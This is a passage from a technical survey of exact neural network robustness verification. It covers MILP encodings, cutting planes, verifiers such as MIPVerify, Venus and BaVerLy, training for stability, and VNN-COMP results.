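| Network | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Gurobi with α-CROWN bounds | GCP-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
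| 6,244 neurons | 37.5% | 41.5% | 32.5% | 47.5% | 53.0% |
| 16,634 neurons | 38.0% | 46.5% | 27.0% | 48.5% | 65.0% |

The cuts closed about half of the gap between β-CROWN and the upper limit on the smaller network, and about a ninth on the larger one. The networks were also trained differently, so size may not be the only reason. β-CROWN led PRIMA on the smaller network, but it had trailed a year earlier in Müller and colleagues' own test, where PRIMA verified 57 of a different sample of 100 images and β-CROWN verified 43.

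### Learning cuts from closed branches

GCP-CROWN depends on a MILP solver finding useful cuts in time, which becomes harder as the network grows. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents BICCOS, which takes its cuts from the verifier's own search instead. Whenever branch and bound closes a subproblem, it has proved that a certain combination of phases contains no counterexample. An inequality can record this. If the closed branch had z1 = 1, z2 = 1 and z3 = 0, the cut is

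z1 + z2 + (1 − z3) ≤ 2,

which excludes that combination and no other combination of these three binaries. Unlike the cuts from CPLEX, it can remove inputs on which the network really behaves this way. That is safe because none of those inputs is a counterexample.

As it stands, the cut doesn't help the rest of the same search tree. Any two branches differ in at least one fixed phase, so every remaining branch already satisfies the cut. It becomes useful if the proof still works with fewer phases fixed, or if the verifier applies it in a different tree.

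In the small network, the verifier can use two cuts to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5. Fixing h1 as inactive gives a bound of 2, so the verifier can add z1 = 1. Fixing h2 as inactive in the original problem also gives a bound of 2, so it can add z2 = 1. With both cuts, the output is 2·x1, which is at most 2. This proof takes four linear programs, including the first relaxation, while the ordinary search tree took five.

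In a large network, a cut of this kind with few terms can rule out part of many branches at once, and generating it requires no MILP solver. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* reports that BICCOS outperformed many other tools from VNN-COMP and solved benchmarks too large for earlier verifiers that used cuts.

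## How do verifiers built on MILP solvers work?

The first verifiers of this kind appeared in 2017 and had few of the refinements described so far. They encoded the network in big-M form, passed it to a commercial solver and left most of the search to the solver's branch and bound. Later verifiers still use a solver but reduce its work, for example by finding good inputs in advance or by specifying which combinations of phases are impossible.

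### Two early verifiers

Cheng and colleagues used IBM's solver CPLEX to compute a network's maximum resilience, the smallest total change that can make any confidently classified input ambiguous. The MILP covers every possible input at once, which makes it much harder than a question about one image. They helped the solver in several ways:

- **Small MILPs for the constants.** For each neuron, a MILP that covers only the last few layers before it gives a smaller M than interval arithmetic.
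- **Early layers first.** CPLEX branches on neurons in the first hidden layer before deeper ones, because their phases influence everything that follows.
- **A known starting solution.** One easy MILP finds a confidently classified input, and another finds the smallest harmful change to it. The smallest change over all inputs can't be larger than this, so CPLEX can discard every branch that offers no improvement.

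To test the first two measures, they took single MNIST images and had CPLEX determine whether a change below a given limit could do harm. These are four of the 20 problems, with a time limit of one hour:

| Hidden layers | Harmful change exists? | M = 10,000 everywhere | M from interval arithmetic | Small MILPs and early layers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | No | 478 s | 187 s | 35 s |
| 2 × 50 | Yes | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 328 s |
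| 4 × 50 | No | Timed out | Timed out | 66 s |
| 4 × 50 | Yes | Timed out | 261 s | 3,198 s |

The two measures sped up ten of the twelve proofs that no harmful change exists, and the other two had taken only 0.3 seconds. But they slowed all six searches that ended in a counterexample. A proof needs a tight relaxation, while a counterexample may turn up early in the search, before the small MILPs have saved as much time as they took to solve.

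More processors also helped. On a network with 200 hidden neurons, CPLEX ran faster with up to 32 threads, but 64 threads gave no further speedup. Computing the maximum resilience of a highway-driving network with 60 inputs and 70 hidden neurons took 37 minutes with 360-fold parallelism. Cheng and colleagues sometimes had to restrict such problems to inputs that the network classifies with high confidence in order to finish them.

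Lomuscio and Maganti used Gurobi to check whether any input in one set can produce an output in another set. Their main example is a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. It has four inputs (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed), three hidden layers of 16 neurons, and one score each for pushing left and right. When the cart is near the left end of the track and the pole is almost upright, the score for pushing right should be at least 10 higher than the score for pushing left. In less than a second, Gurobi found a state that violates this condition, in which the cart is still moving left.

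Rounding errors could make a reachable output look unreachable, so the encoding lets each neuron deviate slightly from its exact constraints. Gurobi minimises the sum of these deviations, and the verifier accepts a solution if the sum is at most 10^−6. The verifier then runs the network on the solution's input to confirm the result.

Most of the control problems took less than a second, but the number of binary variables didn't predict the time well. For a network that swings up a two-part pendulum, one problem with 173 binary variables took 3 seconds and another with 192 took 47. The tests on a text classifier and a digit classifier only looked for inputs that Lomuscio and Maganti already knew to exist, so they provide no evidence about how well the method can prove that no such input exists.

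Both researchers also co-wrote the 2018 paper behind NSVerify, a verifier that uses the big-M encoding with few additions. Later work uses NSVerify as a baseline for plain MILP solving.

### Sherlock: local search before global search

A solver that maximises a network's output has to find a good input and also prove that no better one exists. Sherlock, the verifier in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, separates these tasks. A local search that takes little compute finds good inputs, and Gurobi only has to determine whether any input is better by at least a fixed margin δ.

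Sherlock's local search relies on the network being linear as long as no neuron switches between active and inactive. It runs the network on an input and records which neurons are active. The inputs with the same active neurons form a polyhedron, and a linear program finds the highest output over it. The search repeats from the input that gives this output until the output stops rising.

In the small network, take δ = 0.1 and start at the input (−0.5, 0.2):

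1. The pre-activations are −0.3 and −0.7, so both neurons are inactive and the output is 0. It is 0 on this whole piece, so the local search can't improve it.
2. Gurobi looks for any input with an output of at least 0.1. Suppose it returns (−0.2, 0.5), where h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0.
3. On this piece the output is x1 + x2. The linear program raises it to 2, at the input (1, 1), and the local search stops.
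4. Gurobi looks for an input with an output of at least 2.1 and proves that there is none.

Sherlock reports 2.1 as an upper bound, which is within δ of the true maximum. The method always terminates, because every successful search by Gurobi raises the output by at least δ. Here Gurobi could succeed at most 20 times before the output reaches 2. Each successful search can end at the first suitable input, so only the final, unsuccessful search has to rule out every branch.

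The paper compares Sherlock with Reluplex. Reluplex only answers yes-or-no questions, so the experimenters ran it repeatedly, narrowing the range each time until it was accurate to 0.01. Sherlock had to be accurate to 0.001. Both had 20 minutes for each of 100 random networks per row:

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Non-zero weights | Solved by Sherlock | Solved by Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10 | 50% | 100 (0.5 s) | 66 (2.5 s) |
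| 10 | 2 × 10 | 50% | 99 (1.7 s) | 86 (42 s) |
| 10 | 5 × 10 | 50% | 91 (17 s) | 7 (433 s) |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 50% | 64 (40 s) | 12 (622 s) |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 5% | 99 (6.7 s) | 32 (70 s) |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Sherlock solved more networks than Reluplex in every row except the last, but many Reluplex runs stopped because of program errors rather than timeouts. In the fourth row, Reluplex solved eight networks that Sherlock did not.

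The difference was larger on networks trained to imitate functions of two inputs. With one layer of 200 neurons, Sherlock took 2.4 seconds and Reluplex almost 14 minutes. Sherlock handled four larger networks, with up to 1,500 neurons, in under ten minutes each, while Reluplex reached the one-hour time limit on all of them. The paper reports no runs in which Gurobi maximises the output directly, so it is unclear how much of the speed comes from the local search and how much from Gurobi.

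### MIPVerify: from one image to a verdict

Tjeng and colleagues put most of the effort into the steps before the main solve. Their verifier, MIPVerify, checks one image on the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs as follows.

1. It limits each pixel to within 0.1 of its original value, and to the range from 0 to 1.
2. It computes bounds layer by layer with progressive tightening.
3. It computes bounds on the ten scores and discards every class that can't have the highest one. If no wrong class remains, the image is robust.
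4. It encodes the network in big-M form, adds the maximum of the remaining wrong scores and requires the right score to be lower.
5. Gurobi either finds a solution, which contains a misclassified image, or proves that there is none. If neither happens within 20 minutes, the image stays undecided.

Verification time varies widely between images, which the average doesn't show. On this classifier, almost all images needed no branching, but the hardest one took 1,387 search nodes. The classifier trained on adversarial examples, which has the same architecture, also needed no branching for at least half of its images, but 5% of all its images took more than 3,500 nodes, and one took 50,360.

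Tjeng and colleagues also compared MIPVerify with Reluplex at finding the smallest l∞ change that makes a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. On small digit classifiers that had not been trained for robustness, MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster. They took the Reluplex times from an earlier paper instead of rerunning it, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. On the same networks, the best limit that incomplete verifiers could prove was less than half of the true smallest change, so they could certify a network that tolerates changes of 0.1 only up to about 0.05.

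Because MIPVerify builds its model in a general modelling language, it can use other solvers. On the classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues compared Gurobi with two open-source alternatives:

| Solver | Average time per image | Images left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 3.52 s | 0% |
| Cbc | 18.92 s | 0.52% |
| GLPK | 35.78 s | 3.80% |

Gurobi was about five times as fast as Cbc and ten times as fast as GLPK. A MILP verifier's published speed therefore depends partly on the solver, and it can change with a new solver version even if the encoding stays the same.

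### Venus: when one neuron decides another

A general-purpose solver treats a network's binary variables like any others, even though the phase of one neuron often determines that of another. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) called this a dependency in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* and built the verifier Venus to exploit it.

Suppose two neurons in one layer have outputs a, between 0 and 2, and b, between 0 and 1. A neuron in the next layer computes c = ReLU(a − b). Its pre-activation lies between −1 and 2, so it is unstable. If the solver fixes the neuron with output b as inactive, b is 0 and the pre-activation equals a, which is never negative. The neuron with output c must then be active. Venus adds this as a cut:

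zb + zc ≥ 1.

The cut excludes every phase combination in which both neurons are inactive, which is a quarter of the total. Once the solver sets zb to 0, zc must be 1, so the solver doesn't need to branch on zc.

Neurons in the same layer can also depend on each other. One example is the pair ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) and ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1.5), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Where either pre-activation is 0, the other equals 2·x1 − 3, which is at most −1. Each neuron is therefore inactive where the other switches phase, so the two are never active together. A general-purpose solver can find the resulting cut, z1 + z2 ≤ 1, by rounding, but Venus gets it directly from the bounds.

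Few dependencies exist at the start, when most bounds are wide. Venus therefore looks for them during Gurobi's search, after recomputing the bounds with the phases fixed so far. A dependency found in this way may hold only in the current branch. If that branch has z1 = 1 and z4 = 0, for instance, the cut for b and c becomes

zb + zc + (1 − z1) + z4 ≥ 1.

Inside the branch, the last two terms are 0 and the cut works as before. In any other branch, at least one of them is 1, so the cut has no effect.

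Looking for dependencies takes time, and adding too many cuts makes the linear programs slower to solve. In tests on MNIST, Venus was fastest when it looked for dependencies at only one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities during Gurobi's run.

Venus also splits the input region before it calls Gurobi. It tries halving each input's range and picks the input whose two halves have the highest average share of stable neurons. It keeps splitting only while this share rises by enough to justify the additional subproblems. Because Venus evaluates one split at a time, it can miss useful combinations. In the small network, halving the range of x1 or x2 alone leaves both neurons unstable, so Venus would not split at all, even though halving both ranges would make one of the two neurons stable in each quarter.

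Splitting works best with few inputs. The aircraft networks have five, but an image has hundreds of pixels, and halving the range of one pixel changes little. For images, Venus relies on Gurobi, the dependency cuts, and Anderson and colleagues' cuts for single neurons.

### How much did the additions to Venus help?

Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with NSVerify and with two complete verifiers that don't use a MILP solver: Marabou, from the group behind Reluplex, and Neurify, which combines bound propagation with splitting. The table gives the number of questions each verifier settled, with a limit of one hour per question, and the total time in brackets.

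| Networks | Questions | Venus | NSVerify | Neurify | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 512 | 100 | 100 (1.7 h) | 95 (7.5 h) | 65 (35 h) | 0 (24 h) |
| CIFAR-10, three layers, 2,048 neurons | 100 | 100 (0.2 h) | 100 (1.9 h) | 76 (24 h) | 0 (24 h) |
| Aircraft, 300 neurons | 172 | 170 (5.5 h) | 6 (24 h) | 167 (6.6 h) | 156 (39 h) |

Some of the low numbers may be misleading because each set of questions had a 24-hour limit. NSVerify on the aircraft networks and Marabou on the images probably stopped before trying every question. Neurify ran out of memory on 35 MNIST questions, which count as timeouts. Neurify was the fastest at finding counterexamples.

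For the aircraft networks, Botoeva and colleagues switched the dependency analysis off, so the advantage over NSVerify there must come from other features, mainly input splitting. On MNIST, they tested the features separately:

| Version of Venus | Images settled | Total time | Average on images that all versions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M only | 98 | 13,555 s | 38 s |
| With input splitting | 98 | 11,410 s | 43 s |
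| With dependency cuts | 98 | 9,729 s | 26 s |
| With Anderson and colleagues' cuts | 100 | 6,778 s | 36 s |
| With everything | 100 | 5,953 s | 27 s |

On the images that all versions settled, the dependency cuts reduced the average time by about a third. But the cuts from Anderson and colleagues settled two images that the dependency cuts could not. Two one-hour timeouts account for more than half of the big-M version's total time.

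On this network, Venus was slowest when the limit on the change to each pixel was between 0.05 and 0.07. Smaller limits were faster to check because they give tight bounds, and larger ones because they make counterexamples easier to find.

Venus lets Gurobi choose which neuron to branch on. Its successor, Venus2, makes that choice itself, as Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021) describe in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*. It builds a graph of all dependencies between neurons and picks the neuron whose two phases together determine the most others. In each half of the split, the neurons determined by that phase become stable and lose their binary variables. After four to seven levels of splitting, Gurobi solves the remaining MILPs in parallel. This extra work isn't worthwhile on easy problems, so Venus2 first gives Gurobi the whole problem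 and starts splitting only after a set number of search nodes.

Venus2 settled all 336 problems in the comparison within 30 minutes each. The clearest improvement was on an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons and a perturbation limit of 0.05 per pixel, where Venus2 settled all 25 problems, Venus settled three, and MIPVerify settled none. The dependencies explain only part of this gain, because Venus2 still settled 18 of the 25 when it split on randomly chosen neurons. Much of the gain therefore comes from dividing the problem into smaller MILPs. On problems that other verifiers solve in under 100 seconds, preparing the graph and the MILPs can take more time than it saves.

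### BaVerLy: several images in one MILP

All these verifiers handle each image separately, although users normally want to test hundreds. BaVerLy, from *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, extends MIPVerify to small batches of images from the same class. It bounds the early layers separately for each image and encodes the remaining layers in one joint model, where each image has a selector that determines whether its bounds apply.

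A joint model can have more unstable neurons than separate ones, because a neuron that is active for one image and inactive for another must be unstable in their joint model. BaVerLy therefore runs the network on every image, records which neurons are active and groups images with similar patterns. It learns the best batch size during verification by measuring how many images per second it proves robust with each size.

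Once it has a batch, BaVerLy does the following:

1. Gurobi looks for a misclassification in the joint model. If there is none, every image in the batch is robust.
2. If Gurobi finds one, the selector equal to 1 identifies the image it belongs to. This may be a false alarm, because the bounds at the start of the joint model allow values that no permitted image produces.
3. MIPVerify checks that image separately on the full network, reusing the bounds on the early layers.
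4. BaVerLy sets the image's selector to 0 and continues with the rest of the batch.

The result for each image is therefore as exact as with MIPVerify. The experiments used four MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network, with 100 images of one class at a time. BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast as MIPVerify on average. The largest gain was on a network with five layers of 100 neurons, where the time for 100 images fell from 23.6 to 5.8 hours. On the same network, BaVerLy was only 1.5 times as fast for a class with more non-robust images, because each of those needs a separate check.

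On the first 100 test images, which come from all ten classes, BaVerLy had fewer similar images to combine and was 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast. Choosing batch sizes at random made it 1.5 to 4.5 times slower than learning them. The selectors also appear to be essential, since a version that merged the images into one large box of inputs proved at most two images robust in ten hours, while BaVerLy settled all 98 images in the set in 1.4 hours. But that version also merged the images at the input instead of at a later layer, so the selectors may not account for the whole difference.

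MIPVerify was the only complete verifier in these comparisons, so they measure what batching adds to an encoding from 2017. They don't show whether batching would also speed up complete verifiers that don't use a MILP solver.

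## How large a network can MILP solving decide exactly?

The number of ReLUs alone is a poor guide to whether the solver will finish in time. The largest network in Tjeng and colleagues' experiments with MIPVerify was a residual network for CIFAR-10 photographs, with 107,496 ReLUs. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255, and Gurobi had 1,200 seconds per image. It ran out of time on only 0.31% of the 10,000 test images. With the same time limit, it ran out of time on 16.45% of images for a digit classifier with a single layer of 500 ReLUs.

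### Total neurons and unstable neurons

The next table compares six of their classifiers. The adversarial error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some permitted change. If the solver times out on some images, only a range for this error is known. Each pixel could change by at most 8/255 in the photographs and 0.1 in the digits.

| Classifier | Training | ReLUs | Unstable, average | Time per image | Adversarial error |
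|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual | To minimise an LP-based bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 77.29–77.60% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | To minimise an LP-based bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 2.73–2.74% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | To minimise an LP-based bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | On adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
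| MNIST, 2 × 200 | On adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 9.74% |
| MNIST, 1 × 500 | To minimise a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 14.36–30.81% |

The two small convolutional classifiers differ only in their weights, but the second has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and takes 39 times as long. Under the worst-case count in *Clip-and-Verify*, the 425 additional unstable neurons would make the search 2^425 times as large.

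The number of unstable neurons isn't a complete measure either. The residual network has six times as many as the 500-neuron classifier, but verification takes a twentieth of the time. One reason is that the bounds eliminated an average of 6.94 of the ten classes for the residual network and none for the 500-neuron classifier. Unstable neurons also differ in how loose their relaxations are. The triangle relaxation of a neuron with bounds −0.01 and 2 has a maximum error of about 0.01, compared with 1 for bounds −2 and 2.

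The residual network's low accuracy also makes the result less impressive than the network's size suggests. It misclassifies 72.93% of the test images without any change, so those images are already counterexamples. Only the other 2,707 images need a search, and Gurobi timed out on 31 of them, or about 1.1%.

For the 500-neuron classifier, an incomplete verifier proved 372 images robust on which the MILP solver, Gurobi, had timed out. This verifier was the semidefinite method used to train the network. Combining its proofs with Gurobi's would lower the upper bound on the adversarial error from 30.81% to about 27.1%.

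### The first exact adversarial error

For the small convolutional classifier with 121 unstable neurons, Gurobi determined for every test image whether changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause a misclassification. They could for 438 of the 10,000 images, including 189 that the network misclassifies without any change. The resulting adversarial error of 4.38% was the first exact value for an MNIST classifier at this perturbation size.

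Before this, a gradient descent attack had found failures on 411 images and an incomplete verifier had left 582 unproved, so the true number of failures could have been anywhere in that range. Of the 171 undecided images, 27 had counterexamples that the attack had missed, and 144 were robust.

Verifying the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors, roughly as long as training the network on one graphics processor. Tjeng and colleagues also obtained exact results for three networks with the same architecture, each trained for a larger limit:

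| Limit per pixel | Misclassified without change | Failure found by the attack | Exact adversarial error | Not proved by the earlier verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At a limit of 0.4, the attack missed counterexamples for almost a tenth of all images. It was most likely to fail when the smallest harmful change was only slightly below the limit. Gradient descent starts from a random permitted image, and in these cases probably only a small share of the starting points lead to a counterexample.

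On the first of these classifiers, the median image needed no branching, because the bounds had already shown that about 97% of the neurons were stable and ruled out most wrong classes. With so few unstable neurons left, the first relaxation was usually tight enough to prove robustness, or the solver found a counterexample straight away.

Even when the median node count is low, some images can need far more nodes. For the residual network, 95% of images needed at most three nodes, but the hardest 1% needed at least 1,339. For the 500-neuron classifier, the median was 39 nodes, but the hardest 10% needed more than 17,000.

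Robust training helps to explain why so many neurons are stable. Training a network to give the same answer throughout a small region encourages nearly linear behaviour there, though the network can still behave differently on distant images. This stability may not extend beyond the region used in training. For the classifier with 121 unstable neurons, which was trained for changes of up to 0.1, the number of unstable neurons rose sharply once the allowed change exceeded 0.102.

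### Removing small weights

Tjeng and colleagues tested whether removing the many near-zero weights of the 500-neuron classifier would make verification easier. In each layer they set a chosen share of the smallest weights to zero, then scaled up the others to keep the layer's sum of absolute weights the same. For the last three rows of the table, they also removed a quarter of the output layer's weights.

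| Hidden-layer weights removed | Test error | Adversarial error | Time per image | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18% | 14.36–30.81% | 312 s | 16.45% |
| 50% | 4.22% | 14.60–25.25% | 196 s | 10.65% |
| 80% | 4.22% | 15.03–18.26% | 70 s | 3.23% |
| 90% | 4.93% | 17.97–18.76% | 22 s | 0.79% |

Removing 80% of the hidden layer's weights hardly changed the test error and made verification more than four times as fast. Removing 90% made verification faster still, but the highest possible adversarial error rose again, probably because the network itself had become less robust. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that pruning speeds up verification because the MILP is smaller and because, without the tiny weights, its coefficients cover a narrower range, which reduces numerical problems.

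These proofs apply only to the sparse networks, not to the original.

### Rewarding stable neurons during training

Removing weights after training is crude, because the network has no chance to adjust. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, made ease of verification part of training. For each neuron with bounds l and u, they added this term to the training loss, multiplied by a small weight:

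−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. For both neurons in the small network from earlier sections, with inputs between −1 and 1, l·u is −4 and the term is about 0.995. On the smaller region where their bounds are 0 and 1.5, l·u is 0 and the term is about −0.76. Training minimises the loss, so it favours the second case.

Gradient descent could not use the sign of l·u, a more direct penalty, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The tanh curve is smooth and steepest at l·u = −1 but almost flat at −4, so the term mainly affects neurons that are already fairly close to being stable.

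The bounds have to be quick to compute, since training recomputes them constantly. Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic, with a refinement that lets terms cancel when they pass through neurons that are always active. In the third layer of one network, plain interval arithmetic left an average of 34 neurons unstable, the refined version left 19, and the verifier's tighter bounds left about 15.

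They tested the method on the same architecture of 4,804 ReLUs, with a limit of 0.1 per pixel. Each row of the table adds one measure to those above it. The measure after L1 regularisation sets weights below 0.001 to zero. The next replaces a ReLU with 0 if it is active on fewer than 10% of the training images, or with its input s if it is inactive on fewer than 10% of them.

| Training | Test accuracy | Unstable neurons | Time to build the MILP | Time for the main solve | Proved robust |
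|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only | 99.17% | 1,518 | 651 s | 2,970 s | 19% |
| With L1 regularisation | 99.00% | 505 | 79 s | 22 s | 82.17% |
| With small weights removed | 98.99% | 503 | 19 s | 12 s | 89.13% |
| With one-sided ReLUs replaced | 98.94% | 278 | 10 s | 6.4 s | 91.58% |
| With the stability term | 98.68% | 101 | 5 s | 0.5 s | 94.33% |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a one-hour limit for each, while the other rows cover all 10,000 with a 120-second limit. L1 regularisation made the largest difference and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Removing small weights nearly halved the solve time but left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged, so shorter equations help even when the number of binary variables stays the same.

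The stability term made the main solve 13 times as fast in this test, and between 4 and 13 times as fast across three limits on MNIST. Test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point each time. With a larger weight on the term, the solver was 65 times as fast as without the term, but accuracy fell by one percentage point.

A higher share of proved images doesn't always mean a more robust network. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the stability term raised the proved share from 7.09% to 20.27%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. Counterexamples show that at most 22.74% of images can be robust for the network with the term, and at most 31.28% for the one without it. The network without the term may well be more robust, even though the solver proved fewer of its images robust in the time allowed. The speed-ups on CIFAR-10 were also smaller, between 1.6 and 3.7 times.

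That new CIFAR-10 network averaged only 54 unstable neurons, yet its main solve took 22 seconds, compared with half a second for the MNIST network with 101. Xiao and colleagues also saw some MILPs with few binary variables take a long time, and they left the cause as an open question.

Stable neurons still add to the preparation time, because the verifier has to bound a neuron before it can identify that neuron as stable. Xiao and colleagues trained the larger MNIST architecture, with 48,064 ReLUs, in the same way. At a limit of 0.1, the solver decided each of the first 1,000 test images in an average of 0.27 seconds, but building each MILP took 157 seconds. At a limit of 0.3, about a quarter of the images remained undecided.

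### Networks that barely need a MILP

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks to have good interval bounds on their class scores. Part of the training loss is computed from the worst combination of scores those bounds allow, with the right class at its lower bound and every wrong class at its upper bound. The permitted change to the input starts at zero and grows during training, which gives the network time to adapt.

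Their CIFAR-10 networks had between 8,300 and 230,000 hidden units. To measure robustness, they gave Gurobi ten minutes per image to solve Tjeng and colleagues' MILP, and used a linear program if it timed out. On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, interval arithmetic alone left 8.21% of the images unproved, and the MILPs reduced this only to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255, the solver reduced the unproved share more, from 55.88% to 49.98%.

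For networks with the same architectures but ordinary or adversarial training, this procedure gave no useful bound within the time limits. The same study included a network with 1.8 million hidden units for downscaled ImageNet images, but a complete solver was too slow to run on it, even though it was trained to be easier to verify. Interval arithmetic could prove only that its adversarial error was at most 93.87%.

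These results date from 2018, and verifying networks of 100,000 ReLUs is no longer remarkable. But the results still show that a size record means little unless the training method is also given, because a MILP solver can handle a very large network if training has already removed most of the difficulty.

### Where the limit stands now

Networks trained without regard to verification remain difficult at a much smaller size. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* includes a 2025 test of the full MILP encoding on one such network, a digit classifier with five layers of 100 ReLUs. Each pixel could change by up to 0.026. The solver proved 40% of the images robust, and attacks showed that at most 90% could be. Half of the images remained undecided despite a time limit of 10,000 seconds (almost three hours) per image. The researchers saw no point in trying the full encoding on their larger networks.

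*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, also from 2025, reports experiments on a classifier of the same shape that was much easier to verify. The network was trained with adversarial examples and L1 regularisation. MIPVerify, running with Gurobi 12.0.1 on eight threads, decided all of the first 100 test images for this network and for each of four others.

| Network | ReLUs | Limit per pixel | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Total time |
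|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 500 | 0.03 | 92 | 84 | 11.7 h |
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 600 | 0.03 | 92 | 80 | 18.9 h |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 0.1 | 88 | 69 | 27.9 h |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | 5,704 | 0.03 | 100 | 98 | 32.0 h |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional | 7,144 | 0.001 | 50 | 49 | 4.0 h |

An image took about seven or eight minutes with 500 ReLUs and a slightly larger limit than in the other study. The easier network is also less accurate, at 93% compared with 99%.

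The CIFAR-10 result is probably the weakest in practice, despite the network's size, because the permitted change of 0.001 is too small to turn one stored image into another. Neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file differ by 1/255, or about 0.004. The permitted change also strongly affects verification time. For the small convolutional MNIST network, verifying 100 images of a single digit took about two hours at a limit of 0.05, while the 100 mixed images in the table took almost 28 hours at 0.1.

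The full encoding therefore still fails on many images for an ordinary digit classifier, even with only several hundred ReLUs and pixel changes of a few hundredths. It can decide networks with thousands or tens of thousands of ReLUs if they are trained suitably. Neither of the 2025 studies repeated the full MILP runs on Tjeng and colleagues' networks, so it is unclear how much newer versions of Gurobi have changed these limits. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), exact verification is practical at larger scales for simple models such as shallow decision trees and small ensembles.

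Tsay's 2026 training method penalises unstable neurons and the looseness of the relaxation as well as wide intervals. It measures looseness by how far the LP bound is from the network's real output at each training point. The speed-ups are for networks that approximate a function inside a larger optimisation problem, where the solver has to find the best input over the whole domain. Robustness verification doesn't require this, so the speed-ups may not carry over to classifiers.

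Retraining is also not always possible, for instance when the training data is unavailable. On the ordinary 500-ReLU classifier, using binary variables for only a few selected neurons at a time decided far more images than the full encoding did.

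## Why did specialised verifiers overtake general-purpose MILP solvers?

MILP solvers and specialised verifiers both use branch and bound, but they differ in how they bound each branch, how they choose the next split, and what hardware they run on. The difference in bounding mattered before any verifier in the comparison used a graphics processor (GPU).

### An early comparison

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet, which grew out of research on logical satisfiability, are also forms of branch and bound. They then tested both against a MILP and their own solvers, with one processor core and two hours per property. The MILP used the big-M encoding with bounds from triangle relaxations, and Gurobi stopped as soon as it found a counterexample. Their best solver, BaBSB, splits the range of one input at a time. In each part, it recomputes the bounds on all neurons and solves a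 linear program built from the updated triangle relaxations.

On 500 properties of a shallow network that predicts collisions between vehicles, most methods took no more than about ten seconds, and the MILP was among the fastest. The methods differed more on the deeper aircraft networks, where BaBSB settled 98.4% of the 188 properties within an hour. None of the existing methods, including the MILP, did better than Reluplex, which settled 79.3% in two hours.

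BaBSB didn't win by processing branches quickly:

| Method | Average time per branch |
|---|---|
| BaBSB | 1.81 s |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s |
| MILP in Gurobi | 0.017 s |
| Planet | 0.0015 s |

It took about 100 times as long per branch as Gurobi but needed far fewer branches, on networks with only five inputs to split.

### Seven years of competition

The first VNN-COMP, in 2020, did not rank the entrants, and each team used its own hardware. Two of the eight entrants, MIPVerify and Venus, were built on MILP solving. SAIL (2020), the Imperial College London group that developed Venus, reported that Venus was among the top performers on several benchmarks.

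From 2021 the organisers ran all the tools themselves on rented machines of similar cost. Teams could choose a machine with 48 virtual processors or one with eight and a GPU. α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN with branch and bound, came first of 12 teams, and Venus came seventh. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021), Venus entered only three of the eight scored benchmarks, which explains much of its low total. It scored slightly higher than α,β-CROWN on the aircraft networks, but on fully connected digit classifiers with two to six layers of 256 neurons it settled 47 of 90 problems, while α,β-CROWN settled 70.

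Neither MIPVerify nor Venus entered VNN-COMP in 2022. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)* that all teams used only CPUs in 2020, while the top three in 2022 all chose machines with GPUs. Over the same period, the largest network in the competition grew from about 0.9 million to 138 million parameters.

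α,β-CROWN has won every ranked edition so far. NeuralSAT, which combines bound propagation with techniques from logical solvers, came second in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition had 3,373 problems in its main track and a maximum score of 2,400. These are six of its 13 tools:

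| Place | Tool | Problems settled | Score | Use of a MILP solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 2,344.0 | On smaller networks |
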